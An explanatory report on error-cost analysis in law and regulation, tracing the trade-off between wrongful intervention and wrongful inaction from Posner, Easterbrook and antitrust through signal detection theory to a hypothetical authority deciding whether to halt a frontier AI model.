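# Error-Cost Analysis of Regulation: Weighing Wrongful Intervention Against Wrongful Inaction, from Antitrust to Catastrophic AI Risk

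## What are the two ways a regulator can be wrong?

Error-cost analysis is a method for choosing legal rules and deciding single cases when the facts are uncertain. It assumes that courts and regulators will make mistakes. The analyst assigns an expected cost to each kind of mistake and prefers the rule or decision with the lowest total. Lawyers and economists in the United States developed the method in the 1970s, first for trials and soon afterwards for antitrust, the body of law that protects competition between firms. The method also applies outside antitrust, because licensing boards, drug regulators and aviation authorities have to act before the facts are known, as would any public body with the power to stop an AI system.

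Suppose a country has such a body, and a company is two weeks away from releasing a new frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The authority's testers have spent a month trying to get the model to help them break into the control system of a water utility. The model refused or failed in nearly all of two hundred attempts, but in three it produced a plan that one outside engineer thinks would have worked and another thinks would not. The authority can issue a halt order, which requires a company to stop training, deploying or offering an AI model, temporarily or permanently. No better test will be ready before the release date, and if the authority is still undecided by then, it will in effect have allowed the release.

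Whatever it does, one of four things will turn out to have happened.

| | The model is in fact harmful | The model is in fact harmless or beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority halts it** | Correct intervention: the order prevents the harm | False positive: society loses what the model would have given |
| **The authority lets it run** | False negative: the harm goes ahead | Correct inaction: society gets the benefit |

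A false positive, or wrongful intervention, occurs when the authority prohibits, halts or punishes conduct that was harmless or beneficial. A false negative, or wrongful inaction, occurs when it permits, or fails to stop in time, conduct that was harmful. As in a medical test, "positive" means that the authority found what it was looking for. Lawyers often call these errors false convictions and false acquittals.

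The error cost is the loss to society from a wrong decision, measured against what the right decision would have given. When an authority halts a harmful model, the developer loses its investment and customers lose whatever useful work the model would have done, but these losses are not part of the error cost because the decision was correct. An error does not imply blame. The authority chooses only the row of the table, while the column depends on whether the model is in fact harmful, so even a careful authority with good evidence will sometimes make the wrong decision.

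How often a regulator makes each kind of error depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of cases in a category that are harmful, regardless of the evidence about any particular case. If one frontier model in fifty is harmful and an authority halts every model with ambiguous results, most of the models it halts will probably be harmless. Allowing those ambiguous models looks reckless if half of all frontier models are harmful.

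It also depends on how much evidence the authority demands. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, argued that a criminal court that wanted never to convict an innocent person would have to set the standard of proof so high that it convicted nobody. Actual legal systems accept some of both errors. Posner guessed that in criminal cases, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, perhaps no more than five per cent of mistaken judgments convict an innocent person, and the rest let a guilty one go. In ordinary civil cases the plaintiff has only to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the mistakes should fall about equally on the two sides. With three bad runs out of two hundred and no more tests to come, the authority can likewise make wrongful halts rarer only by making wrongful permissions more common.

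### The three costs

Better evidence would reduce both errors at once, but gathering it costs money. Posner therefore defined the goal of legal procedure as minimising the sum of the costs of error and the "direct costs" of running the system, such as the time of lawyers, judges and litigants. Spending an extra dollar on procedure to save 99 cents' worth of error makes society poorer. In antitrust writing the sum usually has three parts. *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (Baker, 2015) lists the costs of finding violations where the conduct did not harm competition, the costs of missing violations where it did, and the transaction costs of using the legal process. The best rule is the one with the lowest total, which may not be the one that produces the fewest wrongful interventions or the fewest wrongful permissions.

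The third cost is easy to dismiss but can be large. Horowitz (1977), in *Decision Theory and Antitrust*, gives two examples from 1976. The US Justice Department dropped its suits against the tyre makers Goodyear and Firestone after spending an estimated $1 million or more on the pretrial investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, began an investigation of the car industry that its own officials expected to last two to three years, with an even chance of yielding enough evidence for formal charges. Baker adds what firms spend on gathering information before any dispute begins, and what it costs an institution to work out its rules. For the AI authority, these costs would include the testers' salaries, computing time, the time the developer's staff spend answering questions, and any appeal.

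Posner illustrates the trade-off with a question close to that of a halt order, which is whether a licence holder should have a right to a full hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, when an agency wants to revoke the licence. Lawyers had tended to answer from a sense of fairness, or from a formal distinction between penalties and other sanctions. Posner proposed multiplying the probability of a mistake by its cost, with and without a hearing, and comparing the difference with the cost of the hearing. For example, if a hearing would cut the chance of a wrongful revocation from 20 per cent to 10, and a wrongful revocation would destroy $50 million of value, the hearing would be worth up to $5 million. For an AI model, the calculation should also include any harm the model does if it stays on the market until the hearing ends, or the benefits lost if the authority suspends it meanwhile.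 Posner expected such inquiries to give no better than "crude approximations", but thought them worth making because they show which facts the dispute depends on.

### People who never come before the authority

The costs discussed so far all come from the case the authority is deciding. But most of a rule's effect comes from what people do because they know about it. Baker gives an example of how badly one can go wrong by looking only at decided cases.

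Court records can miss the harm done by both excessive and insufficient enforcement. Suppose a city punishes parking in front of a fire hydrant so severely that everyone complies. No case reaches a court, so there are no wrongful convictions or acquittals and no legal fees, and the records show no error costs. Yet a doctor who could save a life by stopping at the hydrant drives on, and other drivers leave lawful spaces nearby empty because they fear that an overzealous officer will ticket them and a judge will uphold the ticket. If the city instead stops enforcing the rule, there are again no cases, judicial errors or legal fees, but a parked car gets in the fire crew's way.

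A rule deters harmful conduct but also discourages good conduct, an effect lawyers call chilling. A halt order would do both. After seeing a competitor's model halted, one developer might remove a dangerous capability from its own model, while another might drop a harmless product because its test results could look similar. Writers who favour restraint and writers who favour enforcement agree that such effects count. *The GAI Report on the Digital Economy* (2020), which recommends the error-cost framework for coping with uncertainty, includes the "deterrence of beneficial conduct" in its definition of the cost of a false positive. Baker complains that people count these effects selectively. In a 2013 speech, Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, discussed how unclear law may chill good conduct but, according to Baker, left out the possibility that it may also deter bad conduct less.

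Baker warns that wrongful interventions do not always produce too much caution, nor wrongful permissions too little. Posner had already shown why. Deterrence depends on the difference between the punishment a person expects for committing a crime and the punishment they expect to receive by mistake if they stay innocent. Punishing more innocent people shrinks that difference and so weakens deterrence.

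The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose a developer expects to lose $10 million to halt orders if it is careless, but only $2 million, through mistaken halts, if it tests its models thoroughly. Testing then saves it $8 million, so it will test if testing costs $5 million. Now suppose the authority becomes quicker to halt but no more accurate, and the expected losses rise to $11 million for a careless developer and $7 million for a careful one. Testing now saves only $4 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer stops testing, and the extra wrongful halts have led to more dangerous models. These figures are invented, and how often this happens is an empirical question, but an authority can't assume that halting more will by itself improve safety.

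Rules can also produce errors even when officials apply them perfectly. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) examines the American rule of the time that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after turning 60. If the aim is to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements, age is only a rough guide. The rule grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should not. But it is easy to apply, because hardly anyone can dispute a date of birth. Diver compares it with two alternatives. A ban on any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" matches the aim on paper but invites long arguments and uneven decisions. Detailed tables of age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure may sort pilots well but are a burden to use. A rule that halted every AI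 model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would resemble the age rule, because it would be easy to apply but would stop some safe models and allow some dangerous ones. A ban on "unreasonably dangerous" models would move the errors from the text of the rule to the decisions of the officials who had to interpret it.

### Where the method came from

Posner's 1973 article, which concerned how courts handle factual disputes, is the usual starting point. Posner acknowledged that it gave too little attention to courts as makers of law. Ehrlich and Posner then turned to rulemaking in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), and Diver later adapted their list of costs to administrative agencies: how far people comply, how many cases the rule wrongly catches or misses, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply.

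Horowitz then treated antitrust enforcement as a textbook problem in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. The enforcer either acts or does nothing, either choice causes a loss if it is wrong, and the enforcer revises the probability of a violation as evidence comes in. The two losses determine how probable a violation must be for acting to have the lower expected loss. Horowitz also saw that a real case involves a series of such choices. An agency decides whether to investigate, then whether to sue, and must predict at each stage what a court will do. The AI authority had made one of these choices before the story began, when it decided to test the model.

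Baker credits Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick with bringing the approach into mainstream antitrust scholarship, in a 1979 article on predatory pricing. A predator sells at a loss to drive out its rivals, then raises its prices once they are gone. The method suits this subject because predation at first looks just like the price cutting that antitrust exists to encourage. A court that condemns price cuts too readily will frighten honest firms out of competing on price, but if it never condemns them, predators will go undeterred.

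Error-cost analysis and the preference for restraint in enforcement have separate histories, but many readers have taken restraint to be part of the method because the version antitrust lawyers now cite most, Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), argues for it. *Antitrust Error Costs* (Hovenkamp, 2022) traces the preference for restraint to George Stigler and Milton Friedman, economists who in the 1940s and 1950s defended models in which competition nearly always prevails unless government interferes. Error-cost analysis came later, and according to the editor's note to a 2005 reprint of Easterbrook's article, lawyers were using it to support enforcement well before 1984. They justified the flat ban on price-fixing by arguing that because courts will make mistakes, it is better to condemn a few beneficial agreements than to allow a larger number of harmful ones.

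*The Error Cost Approach to Section 2 Legal Standards* (Hylton, 2009), an article on monopolisation law, includes a small example that shows how little the method settles by itself. Under legal standard A, the probability of a false acquittal is 1/4 and that of a false conviction is 1/5. Under standard B, these probabilities are reversed. A false acquittal costs $1 and a false conviction costs $2.

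- Standard A: 0.25 × $1 + 0.20 × $2 = $0.65
- Standard B: 0.20 × $1 + 0.25 × $2 = $0.70

Standard A, the more lenient of the two, is cheaper by five cents. If the costs are swapped, so that a false acquittal costs $2 and a false conviction $1, Standard B is cheaper by the same amount. The formula is the same in both cases, so the choice of standard depends on what each error actually costs. Both sides of the debate agree on this. Hylton believes that false convictions are the more costly error in monopolisation cases, but still calls the matter "ultimately an empirical question". Baker, who thinks conservatives have the facts wrong, describes decision theory as "a neutral economic tool".

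The method is also less neutral because everything in the sum needs a price. Posner held that the analysis works even where a law has no economic purpose, provided one can in principle put a price on failing to apply it. That condition is easier to meet for an overcharged customer than for a death, let alone a very large number of deaths. An analyst who leaves out whatever is hard to price favors one side, probably without noticing.

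Easterbrook argues for restraint because new competitors eventually wear down a monopoly that a court has wrongly tolerated, whereas a wrongful prohibition tends to stay. Economists call it self-correction when competition, liability, reputation or learning removes a harm that the authority wrongly left alone. According to Hovenkamp, the resulting preference for inaction has broadly and deeply influenced American antitrust, including its presumptions and burdens of proof. The authority with its three bad runs could adopt that preference and allow the model to go ahead. Whether it should depends on whether the preference still holds when a missed harm cannot correct itself, a question that antitrust seldom has to face.

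## When does the arithmetic favour intervening?

The authority with three bad runs can't know whether the model is harmful, but it can estimate the probability of harm and judge whether it is high enough to justify a halt. The threshold probability is the probability of harm above which intervening has a lower expected cost than not intervening.

Let p be the probability that the model is harmful, given everything the authority knows. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the authority halts the model, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected error cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the model run, it makes a mistake with probability p, and the expected error cost is p × C_FN. Halting is cheaper when

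p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. An authority that halts models when the probability of harm is just over 10 per cent will be wrong in nearly nine of every ten such cases. Its record will look poor, but it roughly breaks even, because nine wrongful halts together cost as much as one wrongful release.

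C_FN is easy to get wrong because it is the loss relative to a correct halt, not the total damage. Suppose a model would bring $10 million of benefits whether or not it is harmful, and would also do $100 million of damage if harmful. A wrongful halt loses $10 million. A wrongful release loses $90 million, because the benefits offset $10 million of the damage. The threshold is therefore 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent. An analyst who entered the full $100 million as C_FN would include the benefits when calculating the loss from a wrongful halt but omit them when calculating the loss from a wrongful release.

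### Adding a test that is often wrong

The probability p depends on the base rate and on the evidence about the particular case. Suppose that one frontier model in fifty is harmful, so the odds of harm before testing are 1 to 49. Suppose also that a result like three bad runs in two hundred is six times as likely from a harmful model as from a harmless one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 49, a probability of about 11 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, the authority should allow the release, but if a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, it should halt the model. If the more sceptical engineer persuades the authority that the likelihood ratio is only five, the probability drops to about 9 per cent and the authority should allow the release even then.

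Putting the two steps together gives a rule for reading evidence. The authority should act when

likelihood ratio > (odds that the case is harmless) × (C_FP / C_FN)

This is the central result of signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies the theory to AI regulation. Each case gets a score that sums up the evidence, and a higher score means harm is more likely. The scores of harmless and harmful cases form two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for harmful cases further to the right. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the test is no better than tossing a coin. When it is 1, they overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen harmless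 one about 76 per cent of the time.

The authority picks a cutoff and halts every case that scores above it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all its options on a graph, with the share of harmless cases halted on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases halted on the vertical axis. An impossibly high cutoff halts nothing, which puts the authority in the bottom left corner. Lowering the cutoff moves it up and to the right, until it halts everything in the top right corner. The curve is steep at first because the highest scores come mostly from harmful cases, and it flattens as each further harmful case caught brings in more and more harmless ones. A useless test gives a straight diagonal, while a good one gives a curve that bulges towards the top left corner, where the authority would halt every harmful case and no harmless one. The slope at any point equals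 the likelihood ratio at that cutoff, so the rule above identifies the point with the lowest expected loss from errors.

Now take a discriminability of 1 and a base rate of 5 per cent, so that the odds of harmlessness are 19 to 1. The policy with the lowest expected cost looks like this:

| Cost of a false negative, relative to a false positive | Likelihood ratio needed to act | Harmful cases halted | Harmless cases halted |
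|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 19 times | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 times | 0.19 | 98% | 88% |

When the two errors are equally costly, the authority hardly ever halts a model. To do so, it would need a test result that harmful models produce at least 19 times as often as harmless ones. The test rarely gives such a result, so more than 99 per cent of harmful models go through. When a false negative costs 100 times as much as a false positive, the threshold probability is just under 1 per cent. The base rate already exceeds that, so the authority halts a model unless the test result lowers the probability of harm below the threshold. This stops nearly every harmful model, but also seven in eight harmless ones.

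The test is the same throughout, but it helps very little at the extremes. Suppose a wrongful halt costs one unit and 50 of 1,000 models are harmful. With equal costs, an authority that allowed every model without testing would lose 50 units, and the best use of the test would reduce that to 49.9. With false negatives 100 times as costly, halting every model without testing would lose 950 units, and the test would reduce that to about 910. The test is most useful in the middle row, where false negatives are 19 times as costly, exactly offsetting the 19-to-1 odds that a model is harmless. Halting every model or allowing every model would then lose 950 units, while using the test would reduce the loss to about 586. So when the evidence is weak and the costs are lopsided, test results seldom change the decision that the costs alone would favour.

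Better tests change this. If the discriminability rises to 3, so that a harmful case outscores a harmless one about 98 per cent of the time, and the cost ratio stays at 100, the authority still halts 98 per cent of harmful models but only 17 per cent of harmless ones. With equal costs, the share of harmful models it catches rises from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. People who disagree about the costs would still choose different cutoffs, but both sides would be far better off than with the weak test.

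If the authority borrows a cutoff from science, it still adopts a ratio between the costs of the two errors, but without anyone having argued for it. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if it would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. Kaivanto objects that this figure is a habit, entrenched partly by the layout of early statistical tables, and that it takes no account of what errors cost. In the example with the weak test, the authority would halt 5 per cent of harmless models and about 26 per cent of harmful ones if it used this cutoff. That policy has the lowest error cost only if a false negative costs about six times as much as a false positive.

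### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto wrote the paper to settle a dispute between two principles for regulating AI. Some people favour the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. Others prefer an "innovation principle", promoted by an industry group in Brussels since 2013, which requires regulators to fully assess how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that moderate versions of the two are compatible, because each requires the regulator to count one of the two error costs properly. Extreme versions do conflict. They treat some value as beyond any trade-off, which is like giving one error an infinite cost, so no evidence could change the decision.

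The model has two extreme solutions, at the two ends of the ROC curve. If a false negative is costly enough relative to a false positive, the best cutoff is so low that practically any test result would exceed it. Waiting for the result would be pointless, so the regulator should intervene at once (a red light). If a false positive is costly enough, the best cutoff is so high that practically no result would reach it, and the regulator should give a green light at once, even though the science is unsettled. An amber range lies between these extremes, where the result could still change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends that the regulator "wait-and-monitor" there.

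When costs are finite, the best policy is never exactly at a corner of the graph, so the regulator has to decide how close is close enough. That depends on how large a chance it will tolerate that a test would have come out the other way. Kaivanto uses a distance of 0.004 from the corner as an illustration. In the example with a discriminability of 1 and a 5 per cent base rate, this makes the light red when a false negative costs more than about 440 times as much as a false positive, and green when it costs less than about 0.8 times as much. With a discriminability of 3, the amber range runs from a cost ratio below one ten-thousandth to one of nearly five million. A serious danger therefore does not automatically call for a red light, because good tests can be worth waiting for even when the costs are very unequal.

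As discriminability falls towards zero, the amber range vanishes, and any imbalance between the two expected costs sends the regulator to one corner or the other. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the scientists or the regulator treat the tests as worthless, whatever their real quality, so they rely only on their own view of the costs, and a new study won't change their minds. One group demands that the government lift every restriction on AI, and the other demands that it shut AI development down.

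"Wait and monitor" is a slightly misleading name for the middle range. The example with a cost ratio of 100 is amber, yet the best policy there halts 88 per cent of harmless models. Amber means that the evidence can still change the decision, but it doesn't specify what should happen to the model in the meantime. The basic framework covers only one decision at one date. Kaivanto allows the value of waiting for better science, which economists call option value, to be added to the costs, but waiting while the model is on sale is very different from waiting while it is locked away.

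Whether precaution is justified depends on the measure proposed. A ban, a cap on users and a duty to monitor each have their own error costs, so each needs its own calculation, which should include side effects. When governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Such harms count against intervention whether or not the original danger was real, and they make a red light less likely. Kaivanto also requires any measure that passes the red-light test to show benefits greater than its costs, including the cost of carrying it out, a final step that much writing on precaution leaves out.

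### Why general-purpose models fit sandboxes badly

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a new product on real users for a limited time, commonly about six months, under a regulator's supervision and sometimes with temporary exemptions from the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first one in 2016, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had followed, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox.

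Kaivanto's model offers an explanation of why sandboxes might work. A product with a few hundred users for six months can do only limited damage. Capping the cost of a false negative keeps the cost ratio out of the range where waiting is too risky, so the regulator can watch the product in use. Watching makes it easier to tell harmful products from safe ones, and it teaches both the regulator and the firm what each error would cost. The firm can then change its product, or the regulator its rules, before a wider release. The "AI Airlock", which Britain's medicines regulator opened in 2024, fits this account well because it takes in AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service.

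This analysis requires the regulator to know what the product is for. A general-purpose model can write text, imitate voices, make phone calls and carry out tasks across the internet. Some users will follow the instructions, some will misuse it through carelessness, and others will set out to do harm or hijack careless users' accounts. Copies that run on a user's own machine easily cross borders. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can list the possible uses or the interventions that might address them, so nobody can supply the error costs the analysis requires. A regulator can put specific applications of a general-purpose model into a sandbox, but not the model itself unless someone finds a different theory to justify doing so.

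That conclusion is right about the sandbox, but it also applies to the alternatives. If nobody can estimate error costs well enough to run a sandbox, nobody can estimate them well enough to justify a full release or a halt by the same method, and the authority has to choose one of those two. A limit on scale may still help when error costs are hard to estimate. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that the best policy can be a quota on a new technology, widened or narrowed as the regulator becomes more or less confident of its safety, and interprets the quota as the boundary of a sandbox. But a quota on users protects the public only from harms that grow with the number of users. If the danger is that one person will use the model to attack a water utility, a trial with 500 users may already be too large.

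### From the cost ratio to the standard of proof

Courts set standards of proof rather than cost ratios, but the threshold formula converts one into the other. The ordinary civil standard, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent, so it implies that false positives and false negatives are equally costly. A standard of 75 per cent makes sense if a false positive is three times as costly as a false negative, and one of 95 per cent if it is 19 times as costly.

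*The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021) uses this connection to argue that plaintiffs in monopolisation cases should face a stricter standard than they do. Lawyers and economists disagree about what "more likely than not" means. On one view, which this report calls the frequency reading, the evidence must be of a kind that harmful conduct produces more often than harmless conduct, so a likelihood ratio above 1 is enough. On the other, the probability reading, the conduct must be more likely harmful than harmless after allowing for the base rate.

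Suppose that 80 per cent of the practices plaintiffs challenge are beneficial, and that condemning a beneficial practice costs twice as much as tolerating a harmful one. The preponderance standard requires a likelihood ratio of 1 on the frequency reading, and 4 on the probability reading, because the evidence must overcome odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the defendant. The standard with the lowest expected error cost requires a ratio of 8, the product of those odds and the cost ratio of 2. More generally, the theorem states that if at least half the practices are beneficial and a false positive costs more than a false negative, the best standard is stricter than the preponderance standard on either reading. The cost condition alone is enough to make it stricter on the probability reading.

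The proof is sound, but the conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption about costs, which Wright and Mungan say they take as given from Easterbrook. As in Hylton's example, different costs reverse the answer. If the 80 per cent stays the same but a false negative is nine times as costly as a false positive, the best standard requires a likelihood ratio of only 0.44, which is weaker than either reading.

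The theorem also takes conduct as fixed. It covers how best to sort the harmful and harmless practices that come before a court, but not how the standard affects what firms do. *Optimal Standards of Proof in Antitrust* (Mungan and Wright, 2019), an earlier paper, allows for firms' reactions and also favours a stricter standard, again on Easterbrook's assumption. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), a far more general treatment, finds that counting errors at trial is the wrong exercise once behaviour can change.

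Kaplow dismisses the usual justifications for standards of proof. High stakes, which judges cite to defend the strict criminal standard, make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and multiplying both harms by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. The civil standard seems to survive mainly because 50 per cent is the obvious number between 0 and 100. No doctor would operate on everyone with a 51 per cent chance of having a disease and on nobody with a 49 per cent chance without considering how much the operation would harm healthy patients and how much sick patients would suffer without it.

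Kaplow argues that when the law punishes past conduct, the court can't undo the act, so what matters is how the prospect of punishment affects people who are still deciding what to do. Lowering the standard of proof deters a few more harmful acts and also chills some harmless ones. Suppose it raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for a harmful act, and from 10 to 12 for harmless acts that look similar. The

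 people deterred from harmful acts would have gained between 100 and 110, or about 105 on average. If each act would have done 300 of harm, society gains about 195 per act deterred. The people who give up harmless acts would have gained about 11 each, which society loses. If the change deterred ten harmful acts and chilled a hundred harmless ones, the gain would be 1,950 and the loss 1,100, so the lower standard would be worth having. This calculation doesn't use the probability that any particular defendant is guilty.

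Judging a legal system by its errors can be misleading. If a system deterred every harmful act and made only a few mistakes, everyone it found liable would be innocent, and it would look like the worst system imaginable. If everyone did harm and courts imposed liability at random, no one would be wrongly found liable. Raising the standard of proof can even increase the number of innocent people found liable, because people who had been afraid to act begin to do so, and some of them end up in court.

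A halt order is mostly a ruling on future conduct, like a decision on a licence, a drug approval or a merger. For these rulings, Kaplow returns to a threshold much like the one derived above. The authority compares the harm it prevents, minus any benefits of the harmful conduct, with the benefits it destroys by prohibiting harmless conduct, and weights each by how common such cases are. The threshold can be very high when the possible harm is small relative to the benefits, and very low when the harm is great. An examiner should want much more assurance from someone who will drive a lorry full of hazardous chemicals than from someone who will drive a family car. Base rates are indispensable here, though courts are often reluctant to use them, and Kaplow thinks it would be harmful to omit them out of squeamishness.

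Halt orders affect how carefully developers test their models, so the authority's own policy partly determines what share of the models that reach it are harmful. If the authority assumes this base rate is fixed, it may choose the wrong cutoff for halting a model.

### Where the numbers would have to come from

Two officials can accept the same test, with a discriminability of 1, and agree that a false negative is 100 times as bad as a false positive, yet want opposite policies because they disagree about how many frontier models are harmful. If one official thinks 5 per cent are harmful, the best policy by that estimate halts 88 per cent of harmless models. If the other thinks one in a thousand is harmful, the best policy halts about 0.3 per cent of harmless models and lets through about 96 per cent of harmful ones. They can't use signal detection theory to determine which base rate is correct.

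The people who built these models acknowledge the models' limits. Kaplow notes that sensible recommendations would need evidence specific to each context, which is "not readily available". Wright and Mungan defend Easterbrook's assumption partly on the grounds that economists have seldom found harm from agreements between firms and their suppliers or distributors. But they concede that reliable estimates of the errors' costs are even harder to find than estimates of their frequency. Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over every number in the calculation, and values the model more for organising the argument than for giving exact answers.

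*The Hidden Rules of a Modest Antitrust* (Woodcock, 2021) describes two schools of antitrust thought that accept the same two categories of error but disagree about which does more harm. The Chicago School holds that courts do more harm when they condemn innovation that looks sinister. The Post-Chicago School thinks tolerating monopolies is worse, because a dominant firm has little reason to innovate and can buy up any rival that does. The US Supreme Court tried to avoid taking sides by having courts examine most kinds of conduct case by case, which seemed likely to reduce both kinds of error. But detailed inquiries are expensive and enforcers' budgets are limited, so the agencies challenged less conduct. In Woodcock's account, this gave the Chicago School much of the reduced enforcement it had wanted.

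## Why did Easterbrook conclude that antitrust should err toward inaction?

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave *The Limits of Antitrust* as a lecture in Texas in April 1984. He wanted American courts to abandon what the antitrust scholar Donald Turner had called the "inhospitality tradition". A judge in that tradition is suspicious of an unfamiliar business practice and forbids it unless the company can show that it is necessary for competition.

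Companies often can't show why a practice is beneficial, even when it is. Firms try dozens of ways to make and sell things. Most of these fail, and a firm that finds something useful may not know why it works. Its rivals are hurt at once and can sue years before economists have an explanation. A ban then looks safe to a judge who sees a failing competitor and a weak justification, because it would end any harm and the company can't say what good would be lost.

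Easterbrook didn't think longer trials would help. American courts condemned some categories of conduct outright under the per se rule, without examining the effects in each case. They judged other conduct under the Rule of Reason, considering everything, including the industry's history and the practice's purpose and effects. But Easterbrook wrote that even twelve economists with all the data and an unlimited computer budget would disagree about whether a practice helped consumers. Courts therefore needed simple presumptions, and since simple rules always lead to some mistakes, they had to choose which mistakes to prefer. Easterbrook preferred to excuse questionable practices, for three independent reasons.

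### Three reasons to excuse doubtful conduct

Most cooperation between firms is beneficial. Partnerships, joint ventures and supply contracts all involve cooperation between possible rivals, and Easterbrook remarked that Exxon alone involved far more coordination than the average cartel. Economists can prove that a usually beneficial practice does harm under special conditions, but looking for those rare cases is expensive and discourages firms from using the practice when it is beneficial.

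Easterbrook's example is tying, where a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another. Suppose 5 per cent of tying arrangements are harmful and courts decide 10 per cent of cases wrongly. Of every 100 arrangements, courts would condemn 4.5 of the 5 harmful ones, miss the other 0.5, and condemn 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the arrangements they condemn would therefore be harmless.

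If courts left tying alone, they would miss all 5 harmful arrangements but ban no harmless ones. Trying the cases would stop 4.5 of the harmful arrangements but would also ban 9.5 harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed harmful arrangement does more than about 2.1 times as much damage as a wrongful ban. Easterbrook picked these figures for illustration. He suspected the real error rate was higher, because appeal courts had reversed 17.3 per cent of civil antitrust cases in 1983, and mistakes about economics are harder to catch than mistakes about law. At 17.3 per cent, the break-even ratio would be about 4. Reversals are a poor measure, though, since a higher court has already corrected those errors.

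Wright (2007), in *Easterbrook on False Positives*, quotes a later speech in which Easterbrook argued that repeated suits shift courts' mistakes towards wrongful bans. If ten courts hear separate suits against the same beneficial practice, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly condemning it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. One such ruling is enough, because a single federal judge can ban a practice nationwide. A harmful practice would almost never survive, since all ten courts would have to miss it. But the 65 per cent figure assumes that the courts err independently, and courts that hear the same economic evidence probably don't. If they always erred together, the risk would stay at 10 per cent.

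Easterbrook's best-known reason is that monopoly tends to correct itself. High prices attract competitors who erode the monopoly, but no comparable force removes a Supreme Court decision that wrongly bans a business practice. Other firms avoid the practice for fear of lawsuits, and businesses that would lose from its return defend the ban. A company that is sued usually denies having used the practice, so judges rarely hear why it might be good.

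Easterbrook conceded that the long run "may be a long time coming", with losses to society in the meantime, and wrote that the central purpose of antitrust is to speed it up. He claimed only that markets correct their mistakes faster than courts do, and he measured neither speed. His own footnotes include cases in which the Supreme Court corrected itself. In 1977 it overturned a ten-year-old ban on certain sales territories, and in 1984 it abandoned a doctrine that had stood for 37 years, so both errors ended sooner than a monopoly that took forty years to wear away would have.

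Easterbrook's comparison of the two errors favors inaction in antitrust because monopoly profits reward whoever ends the monopoly, and because precedents are hard to overturn. Extending his conclusion to another field would require showing that somebody gains by removing the harm a regulator misses, and that the regulator's orders last as long as a Supreme Court precedent. A halt order that expires after ninety days would not meet the second condition, though a permanent ban might.

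Easterbrook's remaining reason is that a wrongly tolerated monopoly often costs less than a wrongly banned efficiency. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at their production cost of $10 each. If a monopolistic practice raises the price to $11 and sales fall to 90, society loses the value of the ten lost sales above their cost, or about $5. The remaining buyers pay $90 more in total, but Easterbrook's efficiency standard treats that as a transfer, not a loss. Now suppose a court bans a practice that would have cut costs by 2 per cent. Society loses 20 cents on each of the 100 units, or $20. The wrongful ban costs four times as much as the tolerated monopoly, so by the threshold formula a court should be at least 80 per cent sure of harm before it bans a practice.

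The result depends on the numbers chosen, so a price rise of 20 per cent that cut sales by 20 per cent would cause a loss of $20, the same as banning the efficiency. Firms also spend money to win and keep monopolies. Easterbrook admitted in a footnote that this could make the total loss much larger, but he set the subject aside because the amount is hard to determine. In the example, if the monopolist wasted only $15 of its extra $90 on fending off competitors, the two errors would cost the same. The comparison also assumes that the harm consists of lost sales, so it can't be applied to people outside the market, such as residents whose water supply fails because a stranger used an AI model to attack the utility.

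### Why the same reasoning bans cartels

Easterbrook kept the flat ban on naked cartels, in which firms agree on prices without combining any of their production. Such agreements reduce output and "produce nothing in return". He cited studies finding that enforcement had lowered bread prices and had cut electrical equipment prices by 4 to 10 per cent.

The ban on cartels follows from the same arithmetic that protects tying. The table below uses Easterbrook's figures for tying and reverses them to give hypothetical figures for cartels. In both columns, courts decide 10 per cent of cases wrongly.

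| Out of 100 arrangements | Tying (5 harmful) | Naked cartels (95 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and condemned at trial | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Harmful, but missed | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless, but condemned | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Total errors with trials | 10 | 10 |
| Total errors under a flat rule | 5, if courts allow everything | 5, if courts ban everything |

A flat rule halves the number of errors in each column and saves the expense of the trials. Easterbrook likewise argued that when a practice is almost always harmless, the law should permit it with a flat rule, just as it bans cartels with one.

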